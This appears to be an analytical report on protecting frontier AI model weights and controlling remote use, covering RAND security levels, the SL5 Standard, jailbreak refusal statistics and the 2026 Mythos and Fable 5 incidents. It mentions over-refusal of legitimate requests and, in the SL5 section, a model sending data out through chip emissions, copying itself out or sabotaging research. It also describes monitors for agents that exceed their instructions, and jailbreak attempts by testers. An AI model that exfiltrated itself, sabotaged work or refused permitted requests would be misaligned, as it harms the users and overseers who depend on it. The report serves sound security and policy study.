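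Some costs are missing from the model. A closed facility can't rent out its chips at night. If its users did all their work in eight hours, it would need about 1,700 chips instead of 580 at the middle speed in the earlier example. At $40,000 a chip over four years, the extra chips would add about $11,000 a seat, which is more than the building costs. Borrowing the money for construction at 5 per cent interest would raise the building cost from $7,500 to about $12,000 a seat. With both additions, a user would have to lose about 13 per cent of their output, or roughly an hour a day, before the lost work cost more than everything else combined.

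Travel alone can take up that hour. If five people shared a seat and each came in one day a week, an extra half-hour of travel each way would use up an eighth of each person's working day there, or $37,500 a year for the seat. Vetting five people would cost only $5,000 more than vetting one.

The balance of costs changes for a room that is empty most of the time. If outside evaluators used a seat for one month a year, the lost work would fall to $5,000, less than the cost of construction. Guards would then be the main expense, particularly in a small building. A 50-seat building with two guard posts, two security officers and three reviewers would need 15 staff, at a cost of $45,000 a seat. Putting the room inside a site that already has guards avoids most of this staffing cost.

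### From 1,000 seats to 100,000

Building 1,000 seats at these prices would cost $150 million, about half of what OpenAI's two-week pause is guessed to have cost. A hundred thousand seats would cost $15 billion and take up 15 million square feet, more than twice the floor area of the Pentagon. Larger rooms are cheaper to build, so the true cost might be half as much. A government could afford the construction, vetting and guarding, which together would cost $2.4 billion a year, about an eighth of what the whole US government was spending to protect classified information in 2017.

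The average loss of work per seat would change as the number of seats grew from 1,000 to 100,000, although the table holds it constant. A sensible operator would give the first 1,000 seats to people whose tasks suit a closed room, such as searching source code for flaws. Many of the next 99,000 people would need live networks, current information or frequent contact with customers. If their average loss were 40 per cent, the total would reach almost $12 billion a year. The total would be lower if their work were also worth less on average. There is little basis for choosing between those assumptions.

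Facilities may run short of qualified staff before they run short of money. On the same assumptions, 100,000 users would need 5,000 reviewers able to recognise a dangerous result, and the facility would want people with that skill as users. With fewer reviewers, files would wait longer and more work would be lost, while less able reviewers would let more exploits out. At the rate assumed earlier of one thief for every 2,000 users, about 50 users would eventually steal something important.

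## Standards for protecting model weights

Most of the estimated cost of a closed facility comes from making people work inside it. A developer that mainly fears theft could avoid that cost by securing the weights and letting users connect from their own desks. Customers never need a copy of the weights, but guarding the weights at the highest levels of security still inconveniences customers, because any connection that carries answers out can also carry weights out.

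### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for model weight security comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and asked the experts how feasible each one was for different kinds of attacker. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against one kind of attacker and includes all the measures from the levels below.

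| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, constant attempts by hired testers to break in |
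| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone with access, mathematical verification of key hardware |

SL3 is the first level meant to protect against insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The main defence is to let staff use the weights only through a deliberately simple program that makes copying difficult.

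RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. To see why the number rises so fast, suppose an attacker has an even chance of getting through any one layer. A single attempt has a 25 per cent chance of getting through two layers, 6 per cent for four and 0.4 per cent for eight. A state that makes 20 attempts will almost certainly get through two layers, and has a 72 per cent chance against four and about 8 per cent against eight. These odds do not hold if one administrator can switch off several layers, or if someone has left a second copy of the weights on a less protected machine.

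The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. They argued about whether the number of people with access has to fall to the low tens, and whether limits on outgoing data are worth the trouble. RAND found real examples of most of the 38 methods, but the levels rest on judgement. It defines SL5 with suitable caution as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by leading states. In 2024 it concluded that nobody could yet build such a system.

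RAND has since adapted the scale to algorithmic insights and designed an inference data centre for SL5, the top level. Others have started to write detailed rules for that level.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the cross-industry task force on SL5, sets out 43 controls in ten families. Almost half of the controls concern suppliers or communications. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. It adds to a NIST catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already follow.

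The imagined attacker has up to $1 billion, several years to work and the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, but it can link several sites, including a city office, over encrypted lines. In classified computing, this is called a closed network. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one shouldn't expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even this would withstand an attack by a leading state.

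The network contains "Weight Enclaves", each confined to one building. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens there, including training, inference and research on a model's internal workings. An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers would find these restrictions intolerable for everyday experiments, so they run those in the outer network under looser rules. For example, a model inside the enclave could plan an experiment and send the plan to weaker models outside to carry out.

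A hardware cap limits the data leaving each enclave. The draft standard gives no figure for the cap because the right one depends on the size of the model. Anything too big for the connection has to travel on encrypted drives. This is a serious problem for a developer that trains one model across several data centres, since the sites constantly exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that some training might work with one exchange of drives a day, but they accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

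People can reach the network only from rooms that follow much of the SCIF specification, and the draft's five staff tiers determine who may enter. The rooms have pairs of interlocking doors and no windows unless safety rules require them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. The machines that run the protected models also need shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding is needed partly because an advanced model might be able to send out a message by varying its chips' emissions, a concern that would not come up in an ordinary SCIF.

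Some of the requirements go beyond what anyone knows how to do. For example, Thiergart and colleagues require all data from outside to be held in a separate area while software checks it for material meant to corrupt or hijack a model, but they acknowledge that no available method is good enough against sophisticated attackers.

A more ordinary weakness is that the developer's own security chief or a site manager approves the rooms. The draft leaves open whether this provides meaningful assurance. Government accreditation didn't prevent the lax practices on the CIA's DevLAN, and a company that certifies itself has even more reason to overlook a fault that is expensive to fix.

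The draft covers development, training and internal use, on a network with no publicly accessible parts. It is intended mainly for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research on their own and are worth more to the company for that research than as a product for customers. Anyone who uses a model at SL5 has to sit in a secured room, so protecting the weights at that level largely restricts use to secured facilities as well. The remaining difference is whether the operator admits outsiders. A developer that followed the draft in full would already have paid for most of a closed facility, and could add desks for approved visitors.

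Security Level 5 (SL5) might not be ready in time for its main purpose. The organisation hosting the SL5 task force expects that, on the default path, SL5 will arrive only after AI can automate AI research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028.

### Serving customers from outside

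RAND's SL5 exempts copies of the weights in production use from complete isolation, which would let a developer keep its remote customers, but RAND adds that serving customers at that level needs more research. It recommends developing something like a hardware security module, the sealed device in which a bank keeps its encryption keys and which uses a key on request without revealing it. A similar device for AI would accept a question and return an answer without releasing the weights. A frontier model is much harder to seal up than a key because it runs on many chips at once and its software changes often.

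SL4 allows for customers, but it requires special hardware at every outside connection and software that inspects the model's answers. On RAND's account, SL4 is therefore about the highest level a developer could hope to reach while selling access over the internet. Even SL4 is ambitious, since RAND thought off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

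A developer could also keep its strongest model at SL5 and sell a weaker one, but this works only if the two models have different weights. In August 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was available only by invitation, while anyone could use Fable 5. The two models have identical weights and differ in their filters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of a company document. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5's. Limiting who could use Mythos 5 may have prevented misuse, but it did not reduce the number of machines from which someone could steal its weights.

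Customers can also copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights, through distillation, which NIST counts among the threats to AI data centres. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they bring real improvement in areas such as hacking or biology. A bandwidth cap meant to prevent theft of the weights would not stop this, because any connection fast enough for a public service could carry that many transcripts.

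### Confidential computing

To serve many customers, a developer has to run the model on many machines, often in another company's data centre. The developer can encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them into memory before using them. Anyone who controls that server's operating system can then copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware.

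In the version that Thiergart and colleagues want, the manufacturer builds a secret key into each AI chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature. It then sends the developer a signed record of its identity and the software it is running, a step called attestation. If the record is correct, the developer can safely send the weights in a form that only that chip can decrypt. The chip keeps the decrypted weights in memory that the rest of the server can't read, and encrypts whatever it sends to other chips, so even the data centre's operator can't read the weights.

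RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next strategic step, and SL4 includes it "when available". In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production. Commercial chips now offer some of it, but Thiergart and colleagues describe several gaps in these chips.

On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code verification still depend on the server's main processor, so an attacker who compromises that processor may be able to access the weights. Commercial designs also aren't designed to stop physical attacks on the chip, which matter a great deal if the chip is in a building the developer doesn't control.

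The third gap is that an attacker might run approved operations in an unapproved order, even on a chip that accepts only approved operations. Two harmless operations, such as moving a block of memory and formatting an answer, could together put part of the weights into the answer. A research design called Ascend-CC has the chip's own software check the sequence. Developers could instead combine many small steps into a few large programs and verify each program in advance. They would not have to wait for chip makers, but their own software would become more complicated.

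Waiting could take years because manufacturers have to add these features before they finalise a chip's design. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable chips will be available by their target date.

Attackers can also sometimes recover a chip's secret key from the stray electrical and radio signals that SCIF shielding is meant to contain. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, judges that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. Chip makers keep their designs secret, so independent researchers have trouble checking the defenses.

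If these problems were solved, confidential computing would be most useful to developers who rent their computing from a cloud provider, because it would prevent the provider's staff from copying the weights. It would protect less against the developer's own engineers, since someone has to decide which code to approve, and it would not stop a customer from asking the model for help with a crime.

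### What outside reviews have found

No government agency has yet published a standard that a developer could use to prove its weights are safe. NIST concluded in its July 2026 draft of SP 800-239 that AI data centres lacked established standards, guidelines and best practices of their own. The SL5 Standard had been out for four months, but it was a version 0.1 from a non-profit group and not yet established.

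NIST's draft is a first step towards filling the gap. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, to find new dangers. On shared chips, for example, one customer may be able to read what another has left in memory. Each server also has a small management processor that works independently of the operating system, so an intruder who controls it can keep access even after the system is reinstalled. NIST recommends confidential computing, detailed logging of requests and answers, and human approval for critical actions. But the draft sets no levels or pass marks, and it leaves buildings, power, cooling and staff to a separate project. The public comment period closed in September.

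Companies often show customers certificates for general security standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined a set of the most widely used standards and found that they were not designed for AI training. Ordinary security focuses on inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves a building. In a training cluster, an enormous amount of traffic runs between the chips, where there may be no place to inspect it and too much of it to inspect. The standards also cover checkpoints inadequately, although each one is a portable copy of the model.

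A certificate of this kind is good evidence that a company manages its ordinary computers competently, but weak evidence that it could stop a state from taking its weights. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific rules to existing standards, much as the SL5 Standard does. It studied only training centres with a single owner and user, so the harder case of a centre that serves the public remains open.

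IAPS is the bluntest of the three, finding that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced states. It gives an economic reason. A company will probably spend too little on preventing the theft of its weights because it would bear only part of the harm, which may also extend to national security and its competitors. IAPS wants governments and companies to share information about incidents, and notes that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone.

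The agreement among these studies is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people were involved in more than one. In 2024 RAND thanked three senior security figures from Anthropic and Google who also contributed to the SL5 Standard, and an author of the IAPS report worked on RAND's study of algorithmic insights. Some overlap is to be expected, since few people know this subject well. Still, unless they want a bigger budget, a developer's security staff have little to gain from exaggerating how exposed their employer is.

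### What developers say they have reached

Anthropic introduced stricter protection of its model weights with Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Its August 2026 risk report describes that protection as adequate against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The protection does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together several unknown flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against them.

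Anthropic's security level differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Both aim at many of the same attackers, but RAND's also covers insiders. Anthropic's remark about its rivals serves its own interests, and it can't inspect their systems. Its admission that it can't keep out foreign intelligence services is more credible, because a company gains little by telling them so.

The risk report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, and a rule that administrators must log in again every hour. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without showing which six. Redacting them may be sensible for security, but readers can't tell whether the caveats are trivial.

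Anthropic's own policy recommends more than this. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the policy's third version includes RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the industry and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 also recommended RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes some of its protective measures. Such recommendations and lists of measures are useful, but they don't show outsiders which attackers a company could stop today.

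Outside checks are just beginning. Anthropic says it aims to have credible, independent reviewers examine its risk reports. In February and March 2026, a member of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. The exercise tested monitoring rather than weight security. In a comparable test of weight security, hired attackers would try to extract a dummy file the same size as the weights, and an outsider would publish how far they got.

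### Attackers with AI

In its scale, RAND assumes that the richest attackers have the best methods. SL4 exists partly because leading states have large stocks of zero-day flaws that smaller groups could not afford to find. AI weakens that assumption. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models could take over its hardest simulated company network without human help, though nobody was defending it. Defences that were good enough for SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop a criminal gang that can use such a model. RAND warned that its estimates described feasibility at the time and might change substantially.

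AI helps less with some of the 38 methods than with others, because a person still has to bribe the engineer, tamper with the chip shipment or walk into the building. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, as OpenAI did with its training systems. But they still have to install every fix, and NIST reports that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018.

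Anthropic's report notes that as developers check their customers more carefully and make their models harder to imitate, the legitimate service becomes less useful to attackers, which gives them more reason to steal the weights instead. A developer that tightens its rules for remote users may therefore also need to protect its weights better.

The attacker might also be the model itself. NIST counts autonomous agents among a data centre's insiders. Thiergart and colleagues list a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as one of the threats to an SL5 network. They have left measures designed specifically for such a model to a later version, but many of the defences against spies would hinder it too.

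### Misuse without theft

RAND excluded misuse of legitimate access from its study. Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a customer with a valid account could ask the model for help with an attack, and the developer would have to rely on the model's training and filters to refuse the request.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection system and obtained an API key, the code that identifies a customer's software. The key gave them access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They took no weights and, as far as Anthropic could tell, saw no customer data. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but they had already been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

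## Controls on remote use: filters, identity checks and approved customers

The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 had a working key, so better protection of the weights would not have stopped them. A developer that serves customers over a network also has to control who can send requests and which requests the model answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have built several layers of these controls, and since June 2026 the US government has had a say in who is allowed past them.

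### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at a water company finds an apparent flaw in the software that runs the company's pumps. She asks GPT-6 Astra to write a working exploit so she can convince the supplier the flaw is real, but a criminal could send the same request.

The first check takes place before a user types anything. OpenAI learns little about a user from an ordinary account. Users who want more permissive treatment must go through Daybreak, the company's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, either by applying themselves and verifying their identity or through an application their organisation makes for its team. Members who want Daybreak Blue, a version of the service with fewer refusals, must also turn on stronger login protection. The takeover of a trusted account is one of the threats OpenAI plans for.

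Her request then reaches the model, which OpenAI has trained to refuse some kinds of help. If earlier activity on the account looked risky, Astra follows a stricter rule and refuses most requests for help that could be used for either attack or defence.

If the model starts to answer, automatic classifiers check the text as it is written. One kind looks for patterns in the model's internal activity that tend to come before harmful text. When it finds them, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the answer. Another classifier quickly sorts conversations by topic and passes any about hacking, or about dangerous biology and chemistry, to a slower model that compares the answer with a list of threats. For users outside the trusted programme, these filters also block some work that the model might otherwise have done, such as combining several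 exploits into one attack.

Another monitor checks whether the model exceeds its instructions when working as an agent. It runs alongside the agent and can pause the work, but OpenAI acknowledges that it may miss something or pause the work too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's estimates for its internal monitoring suggest that this takes a good deal of computing power.

The last stage is to review the whole account, because a series of requests can be worrying even if each one looks harmless. Software does most of this work, and people review some of the cases, though they could hardly review them all. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. If a service handled a million sessions a day, 100 of them malicious, and its filters triggered in 4 per cent, it would have 40,000 flagged sessions a day, of which at most 100, or one in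 400, would be malicious.

If the review finds a problem, OpenAI can watch the account more closely, tighten its filters, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or close the account. A company that resells Astra inside its own product can label each end user's requests, so OpenAI can block one person without blocking the company's other users.

Reviewing past requests means keeping them, which many businesses dislike. Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and says it has lost goodwill as a result. In September it introduced a system for businesses that keeps no data but still monitors automatically for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026).

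### What a room adds and what it lacks

Guards at a closed facility can confirm who enters, but not what they will ask the model. The facility could and should run the same classifiers on its own machines, but it would have trouble keeping them up to date. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, a developer can update the filters for all its remote customers within hours. A facility has to carry the change across the air gap, and the fixed software in RAND's design would make that even slower. The developer also learns less because it can't see which attacks people are trying inside the facility.

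Remote access is also easier to revoke. A developer can close an account in seconds or switch off a model worldwide in an evening, as Anthropic did in June. A facility manager can also turn someone away at once, but cannot recover anything that person has already taken out of the building.

A secured facility is much better than remote access at establishing who is using the model. Someone banned from the facility can't return under another name, but a banned remote user can try to open a new account, and will succeed if the identity checks are poor. The facility also keeps AI agents away from outside targets. A developer that offers remote access relies on monitoring to detect an agent that has started to attack a real company.

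### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the best test so far of whether controls on remote use work for a dangerous model, because OpenAI released it over the network despite its "Critical" rating. Two days before the September release, the company said a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by Daybreak Blue users.

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies already in the trusted programme. OpenAI described them as people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure but declined to name them. Anthropic and Google also put the most capable cyber versions of their models behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

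Astra completes far more requests in some access tiers than in others. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, it completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (what the water engineer wants) with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. Daybreak Blue still has limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that went beyond the programme's purpose.

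So an engineer with an ordinary account will almost certainly fail to get her exploit, even if she is honest. OpenAI warned before the release that its checks could "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity", and might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security, especially during long agent runs. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the paused action and continue, but through the API the task stops. OpenAI said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

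That is a defensible choice for the first model at this level. The people it inconveniences can usually wait for approval, but someone whose network is under attack can't, and they need the blocked functions most.

### What a 91.5 per cent refusal rate means

In the release's most widely quoted result, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

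OpenAI used other AI models to write a fixed set of prompts designed to trick earlier GPT models into giving harmful help. It then sent the prompts to each model being tested and counted the refusals. Allowing for the margin of error, the refusal rate was 88.4 to 94.4 per cent for Astra and 53.9 to 64.1 per cent for Sol, so chance can't explain Astra's higher rate. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

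The comparison still somewhat overstates Astra's improvement. Its predecessors were bound to do badly on prompts written to defeat them, and OpenAI says their scores don't represent ordinary use. The figures of 41 per cent for Sol and 8.5 per cent for Astra don't measure how often either model helps with malicious requests from customers. Both were also measured with the classifiers switched off, whereas in the real service a harmful answer would have to get past those too.

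A fixed test may also make Astra look safer than it is, because real attackers read the refusal and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who kept trying would soon be likely to succeed. The right-hand column of this table adds classifiers that are assumed to stop nine in ten of the harmful answers the model gives. Real attempts are not independent, since someone who fails ten times with one idea will probably fail an eleventh time.

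| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, model alone | Chance with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 59% | 8% |
| 100 | more than 99.9% | 57% |

In the table, an attacker whose account OpenAI closes after ten attempts will probably leave with nothing. If the attacker can open ten accounts, the odds of success are slightly better than even. Filters and identity checks therefore depend on each other. A developer with excellent filters but careless sign-up procedures has less protection than its test scores suggest.

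OpenAI ran a second test, in which attackers could respond to the model's answers and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra beat the earlier models on this test too. This result is better evidence than the 91.5 per cent figure, though newspapers have quoted it less.

A model can also score well by refusing too much, and one that refused everything would score 100 per cent. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna scored 87.5 per cent on the same cyber test, well above the more capable GPT-6 Sol, but the company says some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, including legitimate requests. Test scores mean little unless the developer also publishes how many legitimate requests the model refuses.

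SecureBio, an outside non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with its safeguards. The model refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones, down from 99 per cent. The share of harmless requests that failed therefore rose from about one in 100 to one in 21. The gain in safety may justify that increase, but it affects people who have done nothing wrong.

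OpenAI's complete system has held up reasonably well against attempts to break it. Four private firms tested it with more information about the safeguards than a customer would have, and none found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it says it has since added protections against them. It expects that jailbreaks that work across many different requests probably exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

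### Mythos Preview and the contractor

Anthropic had taken a more cautious approach with Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally but would offer it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The 11 named outside partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 more organisations got access. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

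A handful of outsiders were using the model the same day. They belonged to a private Discord group that collects information about unreleased AI models, and they got in through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors. At least one person who worked for a contractor seems to have been involved. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reported that the group had used the model regularly for two weeks and gave curiosity as its motive. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access reached its core systems. Anthropic's August risk report probably describes the same incident, since the dates, contractors and duration match.

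David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, was not surprised by the Mythos leak. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also said that China must already have got in, but gave no evidence. His first point is a good one, because the chance of a leak depends on how many people and accounts have access, including those at suppliers not on the approved list. An announcement that 50 organisations have access can therefore make the risk seem smaller than it is.

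Facility-only use would almost certainly have stopped the Discord group, because its members could not have used the model from home, whatever one of them knew about Anthropic's systems. The contractor might still have been a problem, since secured facilities need outside technicians too, and Snowden and Martin were both contractors with clearances. But a curious contractor in a guarded room would have had to use a terminal that recorded everything, and could not have shared the connection with friends.

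The facility would have been an expensive way to get that protection. If each of the 50 organisations had sent 20 people, Glasswing would have needed 1,000 seats, at roughly $84 million a year on the earlier estimate. Many of those people would have had to work away from the live systems they were trying to defend. Anthropic could have closed this route far more cheaply by keeping the restricted model off its contractors' systems, tying each login to a named person and an approved machine, and raising an alarm whenever an unknown user appeared. Two weeks of undetected use suggests poor monitoring of the list of users, which would be dangerous in a facility too.

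### The restrictions of June 2026

In April a private company had decided for itself who could use its model. That changed over four weeks in June.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement for vetting models with advanced hacking ability. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. A participating developer can give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences for new models.

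A week later Anthropic launched two versions of its next model. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered when customers asked Fable 5 about hacking or certain kinds of biology. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, was available to a small group of defenders.

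On the day Fable 5 launched, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute wrote that the institute's team had got harmful answers from the model within a few hours, despite its safeguards. After two more days, the team could sometimes get it to carry out several harmful steps in a row. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for nearly any request. Anthropic said no tester had yet found one. The two statements are compatible, but the institute's is more worrying.

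*White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's researchers had also obtained information that could help an attacker, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that Amodei declined.

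At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everybody because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

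In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration of one narrow jailbreak, which it said had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order. Anthropic has an interest in playing the problem down, and Stamos works for an AI security company, but nobody has published evidence of harm from the jailbreak.

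Restricting access by nationality was a strange response to the jailbreak, however serious it was. If the safeguards were too weak, an American criminal could get past them as easily as a foreign one, and most of the foreign users were harmless. The order makes more sense as a quick use of the available legal power, since export controls apply to foreigners. A guarded facility could have complied without shutting because it routinely checks passports. Developers with remote customers now have to consider whether they also need to know their users' nationality, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised.

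The shutdown did not cover the older Mythos Preview, which about 200 organisations, including the US government, could use by then. Dragos, an industrial security firm, and Cisco kept their access to it, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, observed that the export rule, rather than merit, decided who kept access. ENISA's loss is hard to justify on security grounds, because European hospitals and power companies run much of the same software as American ones, and attackers anywhere can exploit a flaw left unrepaired in Europe.

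On 26 June, two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's letter did not mention Fable 5, so the version with more safeguards stayed off while the more dangerous one returned. The difference in treatment makes sense because the government knew who would use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

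OpenAI announced the same day that it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to the roughly 20 customers the administration had approved. It had agreed to this at the government's request and called it a temporary step that should not become "the long-term default", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and customers could use it again the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that it returned with added limits meant to address the government's concerns. Some users soon complained that it refused basic biology questions and passed routine programming tasks to the older model.

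Part of the trouble on 11 June was that nobody had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. An official saw a national security emergency in what one company called a "minor finding". Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now drafting a common scale, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

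The general shutdown was over by July, but the argument about approved customers continued. On 17 July CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use new models early. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval, although the White House called participation voluntary.

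The official's denial and CNBC's report could both be accurate, since the government could approve the customers without approving the release. It would still be deciding who may use the model for the first few weeks. A company that saw Anthropic lose its main product for 18 days would also feel less free to refuse a "voluntary" arrangement.

Officials finished the vetting framework in August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts cheaper open models. The exemption spares small developers the expense of a review, but it could also let an open model with dangerous hacking abilities go unreviewed.

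CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the public had not seen the framework by September. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Large companies had been able to read it in advance, but most open-source developers had not. Stan (2026) therefore argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps the biggest firms. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but companies that wanted it could not find out how to qualify.

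*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late September the government also asked for a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tests them, on the grounds that the companies are American. The institute had found weaknesses in Fable 5 within hours. Making it wait would leave developers less time to fix any weaknesses it finds in later models.

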